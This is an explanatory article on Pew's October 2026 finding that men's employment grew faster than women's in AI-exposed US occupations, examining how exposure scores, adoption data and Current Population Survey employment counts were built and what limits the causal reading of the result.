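# Pew's 2026 Finding That Men Gained More Jobs Than Women in AI-Exposed Occupations

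## What Pew reported

In October 2026, the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan research organization in Washington, reported that US employment had grown faster for men than for women in occupations where generative AI could do or help with more of the work. Most of the difference was among workers without a bachelor's degree. Generative AI is software, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that produces text, computer code or images on request.

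*Men Are Experiencing More Job Growth Than Women in AI-Exposed Occupations* (Smith, 2026) reported the finding on October 22. Nicole Smith is a senior researcher at the Pew Research Center who works on social and demographic trends. The piece is a "short read", Pew's label for its brief web articles, rather than a full report. It follows a 2023 Pew study of how exposed American workers were to AI on the job, which paid particular attention to sex, race and ethnicity and surveyed adults on how they expected AI to affect them. The 2026 analysis tracks how the numbers of men and women in exposed jobs have changed.

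### Exposure and employment

Pew uses "AI exposure" to mean the extent to which generative AI could do or help with an occupation's important tasks, whether or not any employer uses it. Exposure is high in jobs that mostly involve reading, writing and analyzing information, and low in jobs that mostly involve building or lifting. The word "exposure" misleadingly suggests a hazard. Software that drafts an accountant's letters raises accountants' exposure equally whether it lets the accountant take on more clients or lets the firm employ fewer accountants.

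The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) publishes its own AI exposure ratings with a long list of warnings. According to its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026), a rating is not a forecast of employment or wages, or an estimate of how likely employers are to adopt AI. Occupations rated "very high" will not necessarily shrink, and those rated "low" are not safe from technological change. BLS combines five outside data sources, whereas Pew built its own score. The warnings still apply to Pew's score, because both measures rest on a judgment of what AI could do in an occupation, and employers' response to that is uncertain.

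Researchers have to measure adoption, the actual use of AI at work, separately from exposure. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) used a nationally representative survey to link workers' use of generative AI to their occupations and tasks. Exposure scores explained some of the variation in adoption between occupations, "but far from all" of it. In most occupations, fewer than half of workers used generative AI. A high exposure score for accountants is therefore weak evidence that a given accountant has used it.

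Pew drew its exposure scores from the task information in version 30.3 of O*NET (the Occupational Information Network), the Labor Department's database of the tasks and requirements of occupations. Its employment figures come from the Current Population Survey (CPS), a monthly survey of US households that the Census Bureau conducts for BLS and that also yields the official unemployment rate. Respondents describe their jobs, and researchers use the answers to estimate how many men and how many women work in each occupation. Pew measured employment growth as the percentage change in those estimates between 2017–19 and the period from January 2023 through June 2026, leaving out 2020–22.

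### The two estimates

Pew's headline estimates are that each additional point of AI exposure goes with 6.3% employment growth for men and 0.2% for women. The exposure scale runs from 0 to 3.5, with 0 marking the least exposed of the 480 occupations that Pew scored. An occupation at 0 may still include some tasks that AI could help with. Fingerlakes1.com, a local news site in New York State, reports both estimates and most of Pew's qualifications in *Men see stronger job growth than women in AI-exposed occupations, Pew finds* (2026).

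Pew gave each occupation a single exposure score and compared occupations with different scores. News accounts usually describe the estimates as growth "for each one-point increase" in exposure, but the phrase refers to a difference between occupations, not a rise in any occupation's score during the period. Construction laborers score 0.70 and bank tellers 1.64, nearly one point apart. The estimate for men implies that male employment grew, on average, about 6% more in occupations with scores like the tellers' than in occupations with scores like the laborers'. This is a tendency across all the occupations, and growth among tellers themselves may be very different.

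Smith's chart gives the growth that Pew's model yields at the two ends of the scale. Its subtitle refers to growth "for each 1-point increase in AI exposure", but the values in it are total growth between the two periods:

| Exposure score | Men | Women | All workers | Gender gap in growth (men minus women) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4.9% | −0.1% | −2.55% | −4.8 points |
| 3.5 | +17.8% | +0.5% | +9.3% | +17.3 points |

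Among all workers, employment grew by about 9% in the occupations most exposed to AI and shrank in the least exposed. Women's employment in the most exposed occupations stayed almost level, without falling. The 17-point gap between men and women there opened because men's employment rose so much.

Women's employment hardly changed at the bottom of the exposure scale, while men's fell by nearly 5%. The end points in the table imply that the men's line overtakes the women's at a score of about 0.8, the score of carpenters. Men therefore did better than women across most of the scale, but not in the least exposed jobs.

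Pew measured growth in the number of men and the number of women, each against its own starting level, rather than changes in either sex's share of an occupation. The percentages therefore do not show how many jobs each sex gained. For example, if an occupation with 100,000 women and 20,000 men added 2,000 of each, women's employment would grow by 2% and men's by 10%.

### Association and cause

Pew found that the higher an occupation's exposure score, the more men's employment growth tends to exceed women's. This association does not establish that AI caused the difference. To show that, a researcher would need some way to estimate how many men and women would have worked in those occupations if generative AI had never appeared, which a comparison of two periods cannot provide. Pew's estimates could have been the same if the firms that employ men in highly exposed jobs had expanded for reasons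 unrelated to AI.

According to Fingerlakes1.com, Pew acknowledges that its analysis does not establish that AI produced the differences, and that other developments also affected employment between the two periods. Because the comparison starts from 2017–19, the measured growth includes labor market changes from the three years before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Leaving out the data for 2020–22 excludes the worst months of the pandemic but does not remove its lasting effects on who works where.

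Smith also writes that these technologies are new and that it is "too early to tell" whether they will lead to job loss or job growth in the long run, linking to a May 2026 post by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York on job postings. The next sentence, which refers to "early signs of a gender gap", is less careful. It comes straight after a remark about AI's effect on jobs, so readers may take the gap as an early part of that effect. The data support a gap, but they do not show that AI caused it.

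### Two headlines

Pew's headline, about men experiencing more job growth in AI-exposed occupations, is a fair description of the overall estimates. Its emphasis on growth is appropriate because the most exposed occupations expanded. Someone who read only the headline could still misunderstand the finding in several ways, most likely by overlooking the restriction to AI-exposed occupations and concluding that men have been doing better than women in the job market as a whole.

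In contrast to Pew's finding for AI-exposed occupations, recent figures for all jobs show women gaining more jobs than men. *Why Are Women Over 100% of Jobs Gained Under Trump's Second Term?* (Konczal, 2026) used the government's monthly survey of employers, which counts jobs on payrolls. Jobs held by men fell by 6,000, from 79,332,000 in December 2024 to 79,326,000 in August 2026, while the economy added 759,000 jobs. Private education and health services, where 77% of workers are women, added 1,029,000 jobs, more than the economy's entire net gain. By the time Pew published, the general press had covered the trend in *Women hold more U.S. jobs than men* (Arshad, 2026), published by Fortune in September, and *Men are losing ground in the job market. But are women gaining?* (Mathis, 2026), published by The Week in early October.

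Konczal's figures and Pew's can both be right. First, they cover different periods. Pew's baseline is 2017–19, while Konczal notes that the lopsided split is very new, since women took a much more ordinary 53% of job gains across 2023 and 2024. Second, Pew compared the growth of men's and women's employment within the same occupation. If the number of home health aides rose by 10% among both men and women, Pew's method would show no gender gap in that occupation, but most of the new jobs would go to women because most home health aides are women. During a health care boom, women can therefore get nearly all the new jobs in the country while men's employment still grows faster, in percentage terms, within the more exposed occupations.

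Four days after Pew's publication, the news site Axios covered the same analysis with a focus on women's losses. Adkins (2026), in *Women's jobs show greater vulnerability to AI than men's*, opened with women without four-year degrees, who "are losing ground" in more exposed jobs while men with similar education gain. Pew did find that among workers without a bachelor's degree, women's employment fell as exposure rose, but the phrase "more job growth than women" in its headline suggests that employment grew for both sexes, only faster for men. Adkins also noted that women without degrees often work as secretaries, receptionists or customer service representatives, jobs in which AI could take on a larger share of the tasks than it could in truck driving or construction.

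The headline, however, drops the restriction to women without degrees. Among workers with a bachelor's degree or more, Pew found no statistically significant relationship between exposure and employment for either sex, as Adkins reports further down. The headline also contrasts "women's jobs" with "men's", as if Pew had found that women work in the more exposed occupations. The gap Pew found is between men and women in the same occupation, who by construction have the same exposure score, so a difference in scores cannot by itself explain it. Where women work does still affect how many of them the pattern applies to.

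The word "vulnerability" also goes further than Pew's data. Pew measured exposure and past changes in employment, not how badly a worker would fare if AI took over the job. Researchers at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, have tried to measure that by combining exposure with how hard it would be for a worker to cope with losing the job. CBS News' *AI poses bigger threat in jobs with more women, study finds* reports their estimate that roughly 70% of workers in exposed roles could probably move to a job with comparable earnings if they lost their own. Many of these workers are in fields like finance, marketing and science. Financial managers score 3.20, near the top of Pew's scale, but by the Brookings reasoning they may be among the workers with the least to fear.

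Adkins appropriately describes the estimates as modeled associations in the text accompanying the chart, and ends the article by noting that the analysis does not establish whether AI caused the changes. The article also cites a LinkedIn figure that women made up 26% of US hires into AI occupations in 2025, which readers could confuse with Pew's findings. LinkedIn's figure covers hiring into the AI workforce itself, while Pew's AI-exposed occupations include jobs that don't involve building AI, such as bank teller and accountant.

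## How an occupation gets its exposure score

An exposure score summarizes the work in an occupation as one number. Pew started with O*NET, which describes more than 900 occupations, and produced scores for 480 broader ones. Scoring them required judgments about what generative AI can do, so Pew's growth estimates depend on those judgments as well as on the employment data.

In the source note under the chart, Smith names the data but not a rater, and Adkins does not name one either. Pew's 2023 study used the same database and survey, and Pew described its method step by step. That description is the best guide to how the 2026 score probably works, although Pew may have changed any of the steps since.

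### From tasks to a score

O*NET lists the tasks of each occupation and rates how important each task is to the job. For every occupation, it also rates the importance of the same 41 broader "work activities", such as getting information or handling and moving objects. None of these ratings concerns AI. The ratings for work activities run from 1 (not important) to 5 (extremely important). They are based on information from trained job analysts and surveys of people who do the job, according to Pew Research Center's *Methodology for O*NET analysis* (2023).

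Researchers assess AI's impact as a second step. Putka, Voss and Lewis (2026), in *Indexing the Impact of AI within the O*NET System*, reviewed 19 studies of AI's impact on work, 16 of which used O*NET data. In most of the studies, researchers judge how AI affects small elements of work, such as tasks or skills, and then combine the results into a figure for the whole occupation. Some studies define AI by its capabilities, while others start from records of how people use particular products, such as Claude or Microsoft's Copilot. Pew's score is based on AI's capabilities.

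Researchers can have people judge capability or ask a language model to rate each task. In 2023 Pew used its own analysts. Analysts may underestimate what current software can do, or share the same mistaken idea of an unfamiliar job. A language model can rate thousands of tasks quickly, but BLS warns that the ratings depend on which model is used and how the prompt is worded. Without knowing who or what rated the tasks in 2026, a reader cannot tell which of these problems applies.

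The importance ratings then determine how much each task counts. Suppose receptionists had only two tasks. Answering the phone has an importance of 5, and a rater scores AI's ability to do or help with it at 4 out of 5. Greeting visitors has an importance of 3, and AI scores 1 out of 5. The simple average of the two AI scores is 2.5, but weighting them by importance gives (5 × 4 + 3 × 1) ÷ 8, or about 2.9, because AI is better at the more important task. These numbers are invented and Pew's formula may differ, but any score for how far AI could help with an occupation's important tasks needs some weighting by importance.

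O*NET divides work more finely than the CPS does. For example, it separates financial managers from treasurers and controllers, while the CPS counts them together. In 2023 Pew first averaged the ratings of closely related occupations like these, which reduced 873 detailed occupations to about 750. It then combined these into 485 occupations that matched the CPS, giving more weight to those with more workers and using a simple average where employment figures were missing. This step merged administrators of preschools, schools and colleges into a single occupation.

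The weights can make a large difference. If an occupation consisted of 90,000 people in a detailed job scoring 3 and 10,000 in one scoring 1, its weighted score would be 2.8, while a simple average would be 2. The weights probably come from the federal employment estimates for May 2023, which *Men see stronger job growth than women in AI-exposed occupations, Pew finds* mentions alongside O*NET. They cannot come from the CPS, because it does not distinguish the detailed occupations that Pew has to combine. Pew's growth estimates use employment counts that are separate from the May 2023 figures.

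Combining occupations also hides differences between the people in them. If women more often run preschools and men more often run university departments, AI may be able to help one group more than the other with their work, but both get the score for education administrators.

Pew's scale puts the least exposed occupation at 0. The simplest way to do this is to subtract the lowest raw score from every score, which would leave the distances between occupations, and therefore growth per exposure point, unchanged. However, ratios between scores have no meaning on such a scale. Accountants score more than four times as high as construction laborers, but this does not mean that AI could help with four times as much of their work.

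The size of a point is also a convention. If Pew had stretched the same scores over a scale from 0 to 7, men's employment growth would have been about 3% per point instead of 6.3%, but the finding would have been the same. Comparing actual occupations makes the estimates easier to interpret.

### Eight occupations on the scale

The Fingerlakes1.com article gives scores for eight occupations. The last column of the table shows each one's position on the scale, where 0% is the least exposed occupation and 100% is the top of the scale.

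| Occupation | Exposure score | Position on the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Construction laborers | 0.70 | 20% |
| Carpenters | 0.80 | 23% |
| Home health aides | 1.14 | 33% |
| Medical assistants | 1.54 | 44% |
| Bank tellers | 1.64 | 47% |
| Accountants and auditors | 3.09 | 88% |
| Software developers | 3.10 | 89% |
| Financial managers | 3.20 | 91% |

The order is mostly as one would expect, with information work ranking above manual work. Home health aides score higher than carpenters although both do hands-on work, perhaps because aides also keep records and report on patients. Bank tellers are in the middle. They work with accounts and customer information, but they also handle cash and deal with people face to face.

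Accountants, software developers and financial managers score within about a tenth of a point of one another. Slightly different task ratings could easily reverse their order, so differences this small mean little. The gap of nearly 1.5 points between accountants and bank tellers is much less likely to disappear. Secretaries, receptionists and customer service representatives score in the middle or upper part of the scale.

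### Pew's 2023 measure

Pew's earlier measure, from its 2023 report *Which U.S. Workers Are More Exposed to AI on Their Jobs?*, sorted occupations into groups instead of giving each one a score. It covered AI in general, including image recognition but not robots. Pew's analysts rated 16 of O*NET's 41 work activities as high exposure, 16 as medium and nine as low.

The analysts agreed quickly on some activities, such as processing information (high exposure) and performing general physical activities (low exposure). For harder cases, they looked at the detailed tasks within an activity and asked whether AI could do or help with most of them. "Performing for or working directly with the public" includes dancing and auditioning for roles, but also answering customers' questions and resolving complaints. They rated it high because they thought most of its tasks were exposed. They rated "coaching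 and developing others" low because it depends on personal interaction.

This procedure loses a lot of detail because it gives an activity the same exposure rating in every occupation. Working with the public, for example, counts as highly exposed for both a dancer and a call center agent. O*NET's importance ratings can give the activity more weight in one job than in another, but they cannot correct for differences in what the activity involves.

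The next step was to compare the importance of the three groups of activities within each occupation. For mechanical drafters, who prepare working diagrams of machinery, the high-exposure activities have an average importance of 3.28, the medium ones 2.88 and the low ones 2.16. These add up to 8.32, so the high-exposure activities have a relative importance of 3.28 ÷ 8.32, or 0.39. Dividing by the total keeps some demanding jobs from looking exposed just because nearly all their activities are rated as important.

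Pew then ranked the occupations twice, once by the relative importance of high-exposure activities and once by that of low-exposure activities. It called the top quarter of the first ranking "most exposed" and the top quarter of the second "least exposed". One occupation, servicing and repairing coin, vending and amusement machines, was in the top quarter of both rankings, and Pew left it in both groups. High-exposure activities had a relative importance of 0.36 in that occupation, and low-exposure activities had 0.34.

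By this measure, 19% of American workers were in the most exposed jobs in 2022, including 21% of women and 17% of men. These shares depend on where Pew drew the line, and they can't be compared directly with the 2026 scores, which use a newer version of O*NET and measure exposure to generative AI specifically. A continuous score uses the differences among all 480 occupations, including those the 2023 method would have grouped together in the middle. It also requires stronger assumptions about the scores, because a model that estimates growth per exposure point treats the step from 0.5 to 1.5 as equal to the step from 2 to 3.

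### The Bureau of Labor Statistics categories

According to TechInformed, three of the five sources that BLS combines compare AI's capabilities with the tasks or abilities that occupations require. The other two use records of what people do with Claude and Copilot. BLS sorted occupations into four exposure categories (low, moderate, high and very high) and placed 206 detailed occupations in the top one.

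Combining sources makes the result less dependent on any one group of raters, but it does not remove errors that the sources share. All five treat an occupation as a bundle of separate tasks, abilities or activities, and BLS cautions that this ignores bottlenecks and the ways parts of a job depend on each other. For example, if a home health aide has to be in the house to help a patient wash, software that writes up the visit may save some time without reducing the number of aides needed. Averaging over tasks cannot capture this, and the same limitation applies to any score Pew built from separate tasks.

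The BLS categories also lag behind the technology. The three sources on capabilities reflect AI as it was in mid-2023 or earlier, and most of the five sources focus on language and leave out image and video generation. The usage records may be more current but may overrepresent early adopters.

Usage records also disagree substantially about which tasks people use AI for. When Bick and colleagues compared their own survey with chat data from Claude, ChatGPT and Copilot, every correlation between the four sources was below 0.4 (1 would mean perfect agreement). Much of the disagreement seems to come from the difficulty of assigning a chat to a task without knowing the user's job. More than 15% of ChatGPT conversations were classified under "Edit written materials or documents", but only 2.4% of workers are in occupations with that task in O*NET. A lawyer polishing a contract and a scientist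 revising a paper are both editing, but in O*NET their work would count as drafting legal documents or writing up research.

BLS also stresses that its categories are relative. "Very high" means high compared with other occupations, so some occupations would still get that label even if AI could do little in any of them. The 0 on Pew's scale is relative in the same way.

### Replacing and assisting

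Pew's score does not distinguish work AI could take over from work it could help with. In 2023, Pew Research Center gave the example of customer service agents, whom chatbots could replace or make more productive, and deliberately left open whether exposure would lead to job losses or gains.

The BLS categories do not separate occupations projected to lose jobs from those projected to gain them. According to TechInformed, customer service representatives and web developers are both in the "very high" category, but BLS projects that between 2025 and 2035 employment will fall by 5% among customer service representatives, a loss of 141,800 jobs, and grow by nearly 4% among web developers. BLS expects AI to handle more customer interactions, and expects demand for AI systems to support other computer occupations, such as data scientists.

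Occupations that handle a lot of routine information tend to be exposed to both generative AI and older software, so if employment in them falls, the exposure score cannot be used to separate the two causes. For example, BLS expects the number of telephone operators to fall by nearly 28%, partly because companies use automated phone systems, some of which involve no generative AI.

### Exposure and adoption

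Bick and colleagues measured adoption with the Real-Time Population Survey, an online survey of Americans aged 18 to 64 with many questions copied from the CPS. Respondents come from a commercial panel of about 15 million people, which is not a random sample. The researchers therefore set targets for characteristics such as sex, age and education, and weighted the answers to match the CPS. They used four waves of about 5,000 people each, from August 2025 to May 2026, including nearly 14,000 workers in total.

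Workers typed in their job title, and software matched it to an official occupation. The survey then listed the ten most important tasks for that occupation according to O*NET. Respondents marked the tasks they did, and then the ones for which they regularly used generative AI. The researchers used the answers to calculate an adoption rate for each occupation (the share of its workers who use AI on the job) and for each task (the share of people doing the task who use AI for it).

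They compared these rates with several widely used exposure scores. Depending on the score, exposure explained between 5% and 53% of the variation in adoption across occupations, and between 7% and 44% across tasks. A score that explained none of the variation would predict adoption no better than guessing the average for every occupation. The best scores are therefore useful but leave about half of the variation between occupations unexplained, and the worst are close to useless as a guide to adoption. Pew published its 2026 score two months after the paper, so these figures do not show where in the range it would fall.

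Clerical and administrative workers use AI much less than their exposure would suggest. Bick and colleagues report that 16.8% of medical secretaries and administrative assistants use it, compared with a predicted 61%. Privacy rules and the consequences of errors may limit use in occupations that handle sensitive records, and some clerical workers may lack the necessary technical skills. By contrast, 70.9% of special education teachers and 49% of laundry and dry-cleaning workers use AI, roughly double what common exposure measures predict. Workers with more freedom in how they do their jobs often seem to find uses that the scores don't reflect. However, the rates for small occupations such as dry cleaning are probably based on few responses, so any single figure is weak evidence.

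People doing very similar work often differ in whether they use AI, and no task has an adoption rate above 70%. Experience with AI seems to explain more of this difference than age, education or sex does. People who have used AI for at least six months use it for more of their tasks.

AI can affect an occupation even when few of its workers report using it. The survey asks people with jobs about their own use. If a clinic installs an AI phone system and then does not replace a receptionist who leaves, the change does not raise the adoption rate for receptionists. Adoption rates are therefore better at detecting AI that helps workers than AI that takes over their work. An exposure score includes both possibilities but does not show whether either has happened.

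Adoption also grew while Pew's exposure scores stayed fixed. The share of workers using generative AI for their jobs rose from 33% in August 2024, when the survey first asked about it, to 45% in May 2026. Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker* gives 40.5% for August 2026, with AI used for 5.3% of all working hours. Pew's later employment period begins in January 2023, weeks after ChatGPT's release, when far fewer people can have been using such tools at work, yet each occupation has the same score for those months as for the first half of 2026.

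### When the measure changes the ranking

Studies that relate exposure to employment have reported positive, negative and neutral effects. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research* says this is unsurprising because researchers calculate their scores differently and ask different questions. The effect of the choice of measure is easiest to see in particular occupations.

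Chief executives had only medium exposure in Pew's 2023 study, below occupations such as data entry keyers. Their job involves a lot of negotiating, persuading and supervising, and Pew's analysts thought AI was further from doing work that depends on personal interaction. But chief executives are among the heaviest users of AI in the survey by Bick and colleagues, with an adoption rate of around 80%. They can decide how they work, and they have plenty of documents to read and write, even if those are not the most important part of the job.

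Receptionists are in the middle or upper part of Pew's 2026 exposure scale, but only 7.6% of receptionists and information clerks report using AI at work, one of the lowest rates of any occupation. If Pew had ranked occupations by adoption instead of exposure, receptionists would have been near the bottom, next to animal caretakers. The same employment figures could then have produced a different estimate for women without a degree, many of whom work in similar jobs.

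## How employment growth is measured and tied to exposure

Each occupation's exposure score is fixed, so all the change in Pew's analysis comes from the Current Population Survey data. For each occupation, Pew needed the number of men and the number of women working in it during two periods, 2017–19 and January 2023 through June 2026.

### The two periods

The CPS covers people's work in one week of each month. A single month's sample is too small to count men and women in hundreds of occupations, so researchers combine months. For its 2023 study, Pew Research Center merged the twelve monthly files of 2022 into one. The 2026 analysis has 36 monthly files for the earlier period and 41 for the later one, which lacks October 2025 because a government shutdown stopped the survey that month. Because the periods differ in length, the natural comparison is of average monthly employment.

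The Census Bureau gives each respondent a weight, the number of people that respondent represents. Adding up the weights of the men who work as bank tellers gives an estimate of the number of male tellers. If that estimate averaged 50,000 in the first period and 46,000 in the second, employment growth would be −8%. Only a person's main job counts, so an accountant who drives a taxi in the evenings counts only as an accountant.

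The midpoints of the two periods are July 2018 and around the start of October 2024, a little over six years apart. In Pew's model, men's employment over that time grew 17.8% at the top of the exposure scale, or about 2.7% a year, and fell 4.9% at the bottom, or about 0.8% a year.

In a note under the chart, Smith excludes 2020–22 without giving a reason, but the pandemic is the obvious one. In spring 2020 restaurants, hotels and shops shed workers much faster than offices whose staff could work from home. Office work tends to have higher exposure scores, so including those months would have made employment appear to rise with exposure for reasons unrelated to AI. The exclusion also avoids a smaller problem with the occupation codes introduced in January 2020. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Corrections to Current Population Survey Estimates for January through July 2020*, the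 new codes led to errors, mainly in a small number of occupations, which BLS corrected that September.

Because the comparison leaves out three years, it cannot show when the gap opened. Pew would have found the same result whether men had gained their whole lead in 2021 and kept it or gained it gradually since 2023.

The two periods also contain different mixes of seasons. January through June makes up half of the months in 2017–19 but 24 of the 41 months in the later period. Suppose an outdoor occupation employs 10% more people in the second half of each year than in the first. Unless Pew adjusted for the season, its employment would appear to fall by about 0.8% between the periods even with no underlying change. This small error largely cancels out when men and women in the occupation have the same seasonal pattern.

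### Comparing men and women in the same occupation

*Men see stronger job growth than women in AI-exposed occupations, Pew finds* reports that Pew first compared men and women within each occupation, then examined whether the gap widened as exposure increased.

In an invented occupation with an exposure score of 1, men's employment grows by 3% and women's by 2%, a gender gap of 1 percentage point. In another with a score of 3, men's employment falls by 5% and women's by 15%, a gap of 10 percentage points. The gap is 9 percentage points larger in the second occupation, or 4.5 for each point of exposure, even though both men and women lost jobs there. The gap can therefore widen with exposure whether employment in the exposed occupations grows or shrinks, and only the separate figures for men and women show which happened.

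Comparing within occupations removes anything that changes men's and women's employment by the same percentage, including many measurement errors.

Influences that affect men and women in the same occupation differently do not cancel out. If such an influence is stronger in highly exposed occupations, the gap will widen with exposure whether or not AI contributes to it.

### Reconstructing the model

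Pew's published figures fit a simple model. It is a reconstruction from those figures, not Pew's own description of its method:

ln(after ÷ before) = a + b × score

"Before" and "after" are the numbers of people employed in the two periods, and ln is the natural logarithm. The constant a sets employment growth at an exposure score of 0, and b sets how much growth changes with each point of exposure. Because the model uses logarithms, each point multiplies the ratio of after to before by a fixed factor rather than adding a fixed number of percentage points.

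For men, a 4.9% decline at a score of 0 is a ratio of 0.951, and 17.8% growth at a score of 3.5 is a ratio of 1.178. Dividing the second ratio by the first gives 1.239 over 3.5 points. The factor for each point is therefore 1.239^(1/3.5), or about 1.063, which matches the 6.3% that Pew published. For women, the same calculation, (1.005 ÷ 0.999)^(1/3.5), gives about 1.002, which matches the published 0.2%.

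A model that added the same number of percentage points for each point of exposure would not fit the men's figures. Men's growth rises by 22.7 percentage points between the two ends of the scale, or 6.5 per point, and rounding in the published figures is too small to explain the difference between 6.5 and 6.3. The women's line is so flat that both models give 0.2.

The constants are a = −0.0502 and b = 0.0612 for men, and a = −0.0010 and b = 0.0017 for women. With these, the model gives a growth figure for any score:

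| Exposure score | Occupation with that score | Men | Women | Gender gap in growth (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Least exposed occupation | −4.9% | −0.1% | −5 points |
| 0.70 | Construction laborers | −0.7% | 0.0% | −1 point |
| 1.14 | Home health aides | +2.0% | +0.1% | +2 points |
| 1.64 | Bank tellers | +5.1% | +0.2% | +5 points |
| 3.10 | Software developers | +15.0% | +0.4% | +15 points |
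| 3.5 | Top of the scale | +17.8% | +0.5% | +17 points |

The men's line overtakes the women's at a score of about 0.83, where −0.0502 + 0.0612 × score = −0.0010 + 0.0017 × score.

In the model, men's employment grows by only 1.1%, not 6.3%, in an occupation with a score of 1, because men start from a 4.9% decline at a score of 0.

The figures in the table are also estimates calculated from each occupation's exposure score, not counts of its workers. For software developers, who have a score of 3.10, the calculation for men is −0.0502 + 0.0612 × 3.10, or about 0.139, which corresponds to growth of 15%. Accountants, with a score of 3.09, get almost exactly the same figure, regardless of how the number of men in either profession changed.

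### Typical occupations and typical workers

The women's line is surprisingly low. The CPS counted about 73 million employed women in an average month of 2018. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Adjustments to Household Survey Population Estimates in January 2026* (2026) gives the published figure for December 2025 as 77.3 million, about 6% higher. The model's estimate of growth in women's employment does not exceed 0.5% at any exposure score.

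The likely explanation is that Pew's model gives every occupation roughly equal weight, however many people work in it. If larger occupations counted for more, the women's line would have to average close to women's total growth. The figures for all workers also support this explanation, because at both ends of the scale they are almost exactly halfway between the men's and women's figures, as one would expect if the two sexes counted equally regardless of their numbers.

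Whether occupations are weighted by size affects what the finding means. Two occupations could have the same exposure score, one with a million men and 2% growth, the other with 10,000 men and 30% growth. Their average growth would be 16%, but the total number of men in them would grow by only 2.3%. If Pew did count occupations equally, men's 17.8% growth at the top of the scale describes a typical highly exposed occupation, and the typical man in highly exposed work may have been in an occupation that grew much less. Repeating the analysis with occupations weighted by size would show how much this matters.

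### The straight-line assumption

The model assumes that every point of exposure makes the same proportional difference. The data may not fit that assumption, and two end points are not enough to test it.

Women's nearly flat line could mean that their employment hardly changed at any level of exposure, or it could be a straight line fitted to a curved pattern. If women's employment grew by 4% in the least and most exposed occupations and fell by 6% in between, the best-fitting straight line could still be flat. It would be least accurate around the middle of the scale, where many clerical jobs are. The overall line may combine different patterns, since Pew's separate estimates for women without a degree slope clearly downward.

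The fitted values are least certain at the ends of the scale. Only the least exposed occupation scores 0, and even financial managers, at 3.20, are below the top. A few unusual occupations near an end can change the slope of the whole line, so the 17-point gap at 3.5 is less certain than the 5-point gap at the bank tellers' score.

Dividing the occupations into, say, five groups by exposure and showing men's and women's growth in each would be a simple way to check how job growth varies with exposure. Removing one family of occupations at a time, starting with computer jobs, would show whether men's 6.3% figure depends on any one of them.

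### Small samples

Some of the 480 occupations have few workers of one sex, so estimates of that group's job growth can be imprecise. For a simple random sample, the standard error of a group's count is roughly the count divided by the square root of the number of people sampled in that group. If the CPS reached a different 100 women carpenters in each period, the standard error would be about 10% for each estimate and about 14% for the change between them. An apparent rise or fall of 20% could easily be chance.

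The monthly files contain more records than people. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *2025 federal government shutdown impact on the Current Population Survey*, a household takes part for four months, leaves for eight and returns for four more. One carpenter can therefore appear in eight monthly files, but those records provide much less information about the number of carpenters than interviews with eight different people would.

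Chance errors in particular occupations should mostly average out over 480 of them, so they make the estimated slope less precise but don't bias it. Occupations in which the sample contains no women, or no men, are harder to deal with, because percentage growth from zero and the logarithm of zero are both undefined. Either of two approaches could produce Pew's end points. A researcher can drop these occupations, which limits the comparison to those where both sexes work in reasonable numbers, or use a method that accepts zeros, such as Poisson regression, which models the counts directly.

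Splitting the sample by education as well as sex makes every group smaller. Brookings notes a similar problem with age, because the CPS sample is much smaller than the payroll records of the company ADP, which limits how finely researchers can divide workers by both age and exposure. The payroll records also differ from the CPS in more than size. Fortune (2026) reports that in payroll data on 4.6 million workers, the gender gap is about the same size at every level of exposure.

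Pew tested its estimates for statistical significance, or whether each slope was further from zero than chance variation would normally produce. The headline finding depends on the slope of the gap between men's and women's growth. Even if men's growth were clearly related to exposure and women's were not, the difference between the two slopes could still be within the range of chance.

A significance test accounts only for chance variation. If the survey changed how it classified workers between the two periods, a larger sample would make the estimate more precise but would not reduce the resulting error.

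### New occupation codes in 2020

The survey changed its occupation classification. When respondents describe their work, the Census Bureau assigns it a code from a list of occupations. The survey began using the 2010 list in January 2011, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Historical comparability of occupation and industry data from the Current Population Survey*. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2021) replaced it with the 2018 list in January 2020, without recoding earlier data. Pew's data are therefore coded with the 2010 list throughout the first period and the 2018 list throughout the second.

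Beckhusen (2020), in *Recent Changes in the Census Industry and Occupation Classification Systems*, writes that most detailed occupations on the new occupation list are not directly comparable with those on the old one. Even a category that kept its title may cover different jobs. "Managers, all other" is on both lists, but it included project managers in 2010, and they had their own category by 2018. Laughlin, in *From a 6 Digit to a 4 Digit Code*, adds that the old list probably split project managers among "managers, all other", business operations specialists, and "computer occupations, all other".

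To compare the periods, a researcher has to estimate how many people in each old category would belong in each new one. The Census Bureau publishes conversion rates for this. It calculated them by assigning both an old and a new code to records from four years of another large survey. It provides separate rates by sex and by education, and the rates by sex are essential for Pew's comparison of men and women.

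Suppose an old category contained 100,000 men and 100,000 women, and that 20% of the men and 10% of the women were really project managers. Nobody changes jobs between the two periods, but the new codes count project managers separately, leaving 80,000 men and 90,000 women in the category. A researcher who applied a single conversion rate of 15% to the first period would estimate that the category had contained 85,000 of each, and would conclude that men's employment had fallen by about 6% and women's had risen by about 6%. The same rate would give 15,000 male and 15,000 female project managers in the first period. Since the second period has 20,000 men and 10,000 women in that job, men would appear to have gained 33% and women to have lost 33%.

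These errors cancel out in the total number of workers, but not in a model that weights every occupation equally, because the small new category has the larger percentage errors. In this example, such a model would show a gap in men's favor that did not exist. All three old categories that Laughlin lists are largely office work, which tends to be highly exposed, so conversion errors may well be related to exposure.

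Another way to bridge the lists is to use a version of the codes that the data provider IPUMS has harmonized across decades, as the American Institute for Boys and Men did to study men's and women's occupations over fifty years. Harmonized codes avoid the worst breaks, but IPUMS still has to decide where to place people from split or merged categories. When an earlier list changed, BLS published conversion factors and warned that the results would show general trends but probably not suit precise comparisons between two dates. Pew compares two periods, so its result could depend on how it converted the codes. Running the analysis with two different conversions would be one of the most useful checks on that result.

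### Population revisions

The survey's weights depend on Census Bureau estimates of the population by age, sex, race and Hispanic ethnicity, which BLS calls population controls. BLS updates these controls every January and does not normally revise earlier months, so measured employment can jump from December to January simply because the weights changed. In January 2025, measured employment rose by 2,234,000, and the new controls accounted for 2,000,000 of that, according to Richmond Fed figures.

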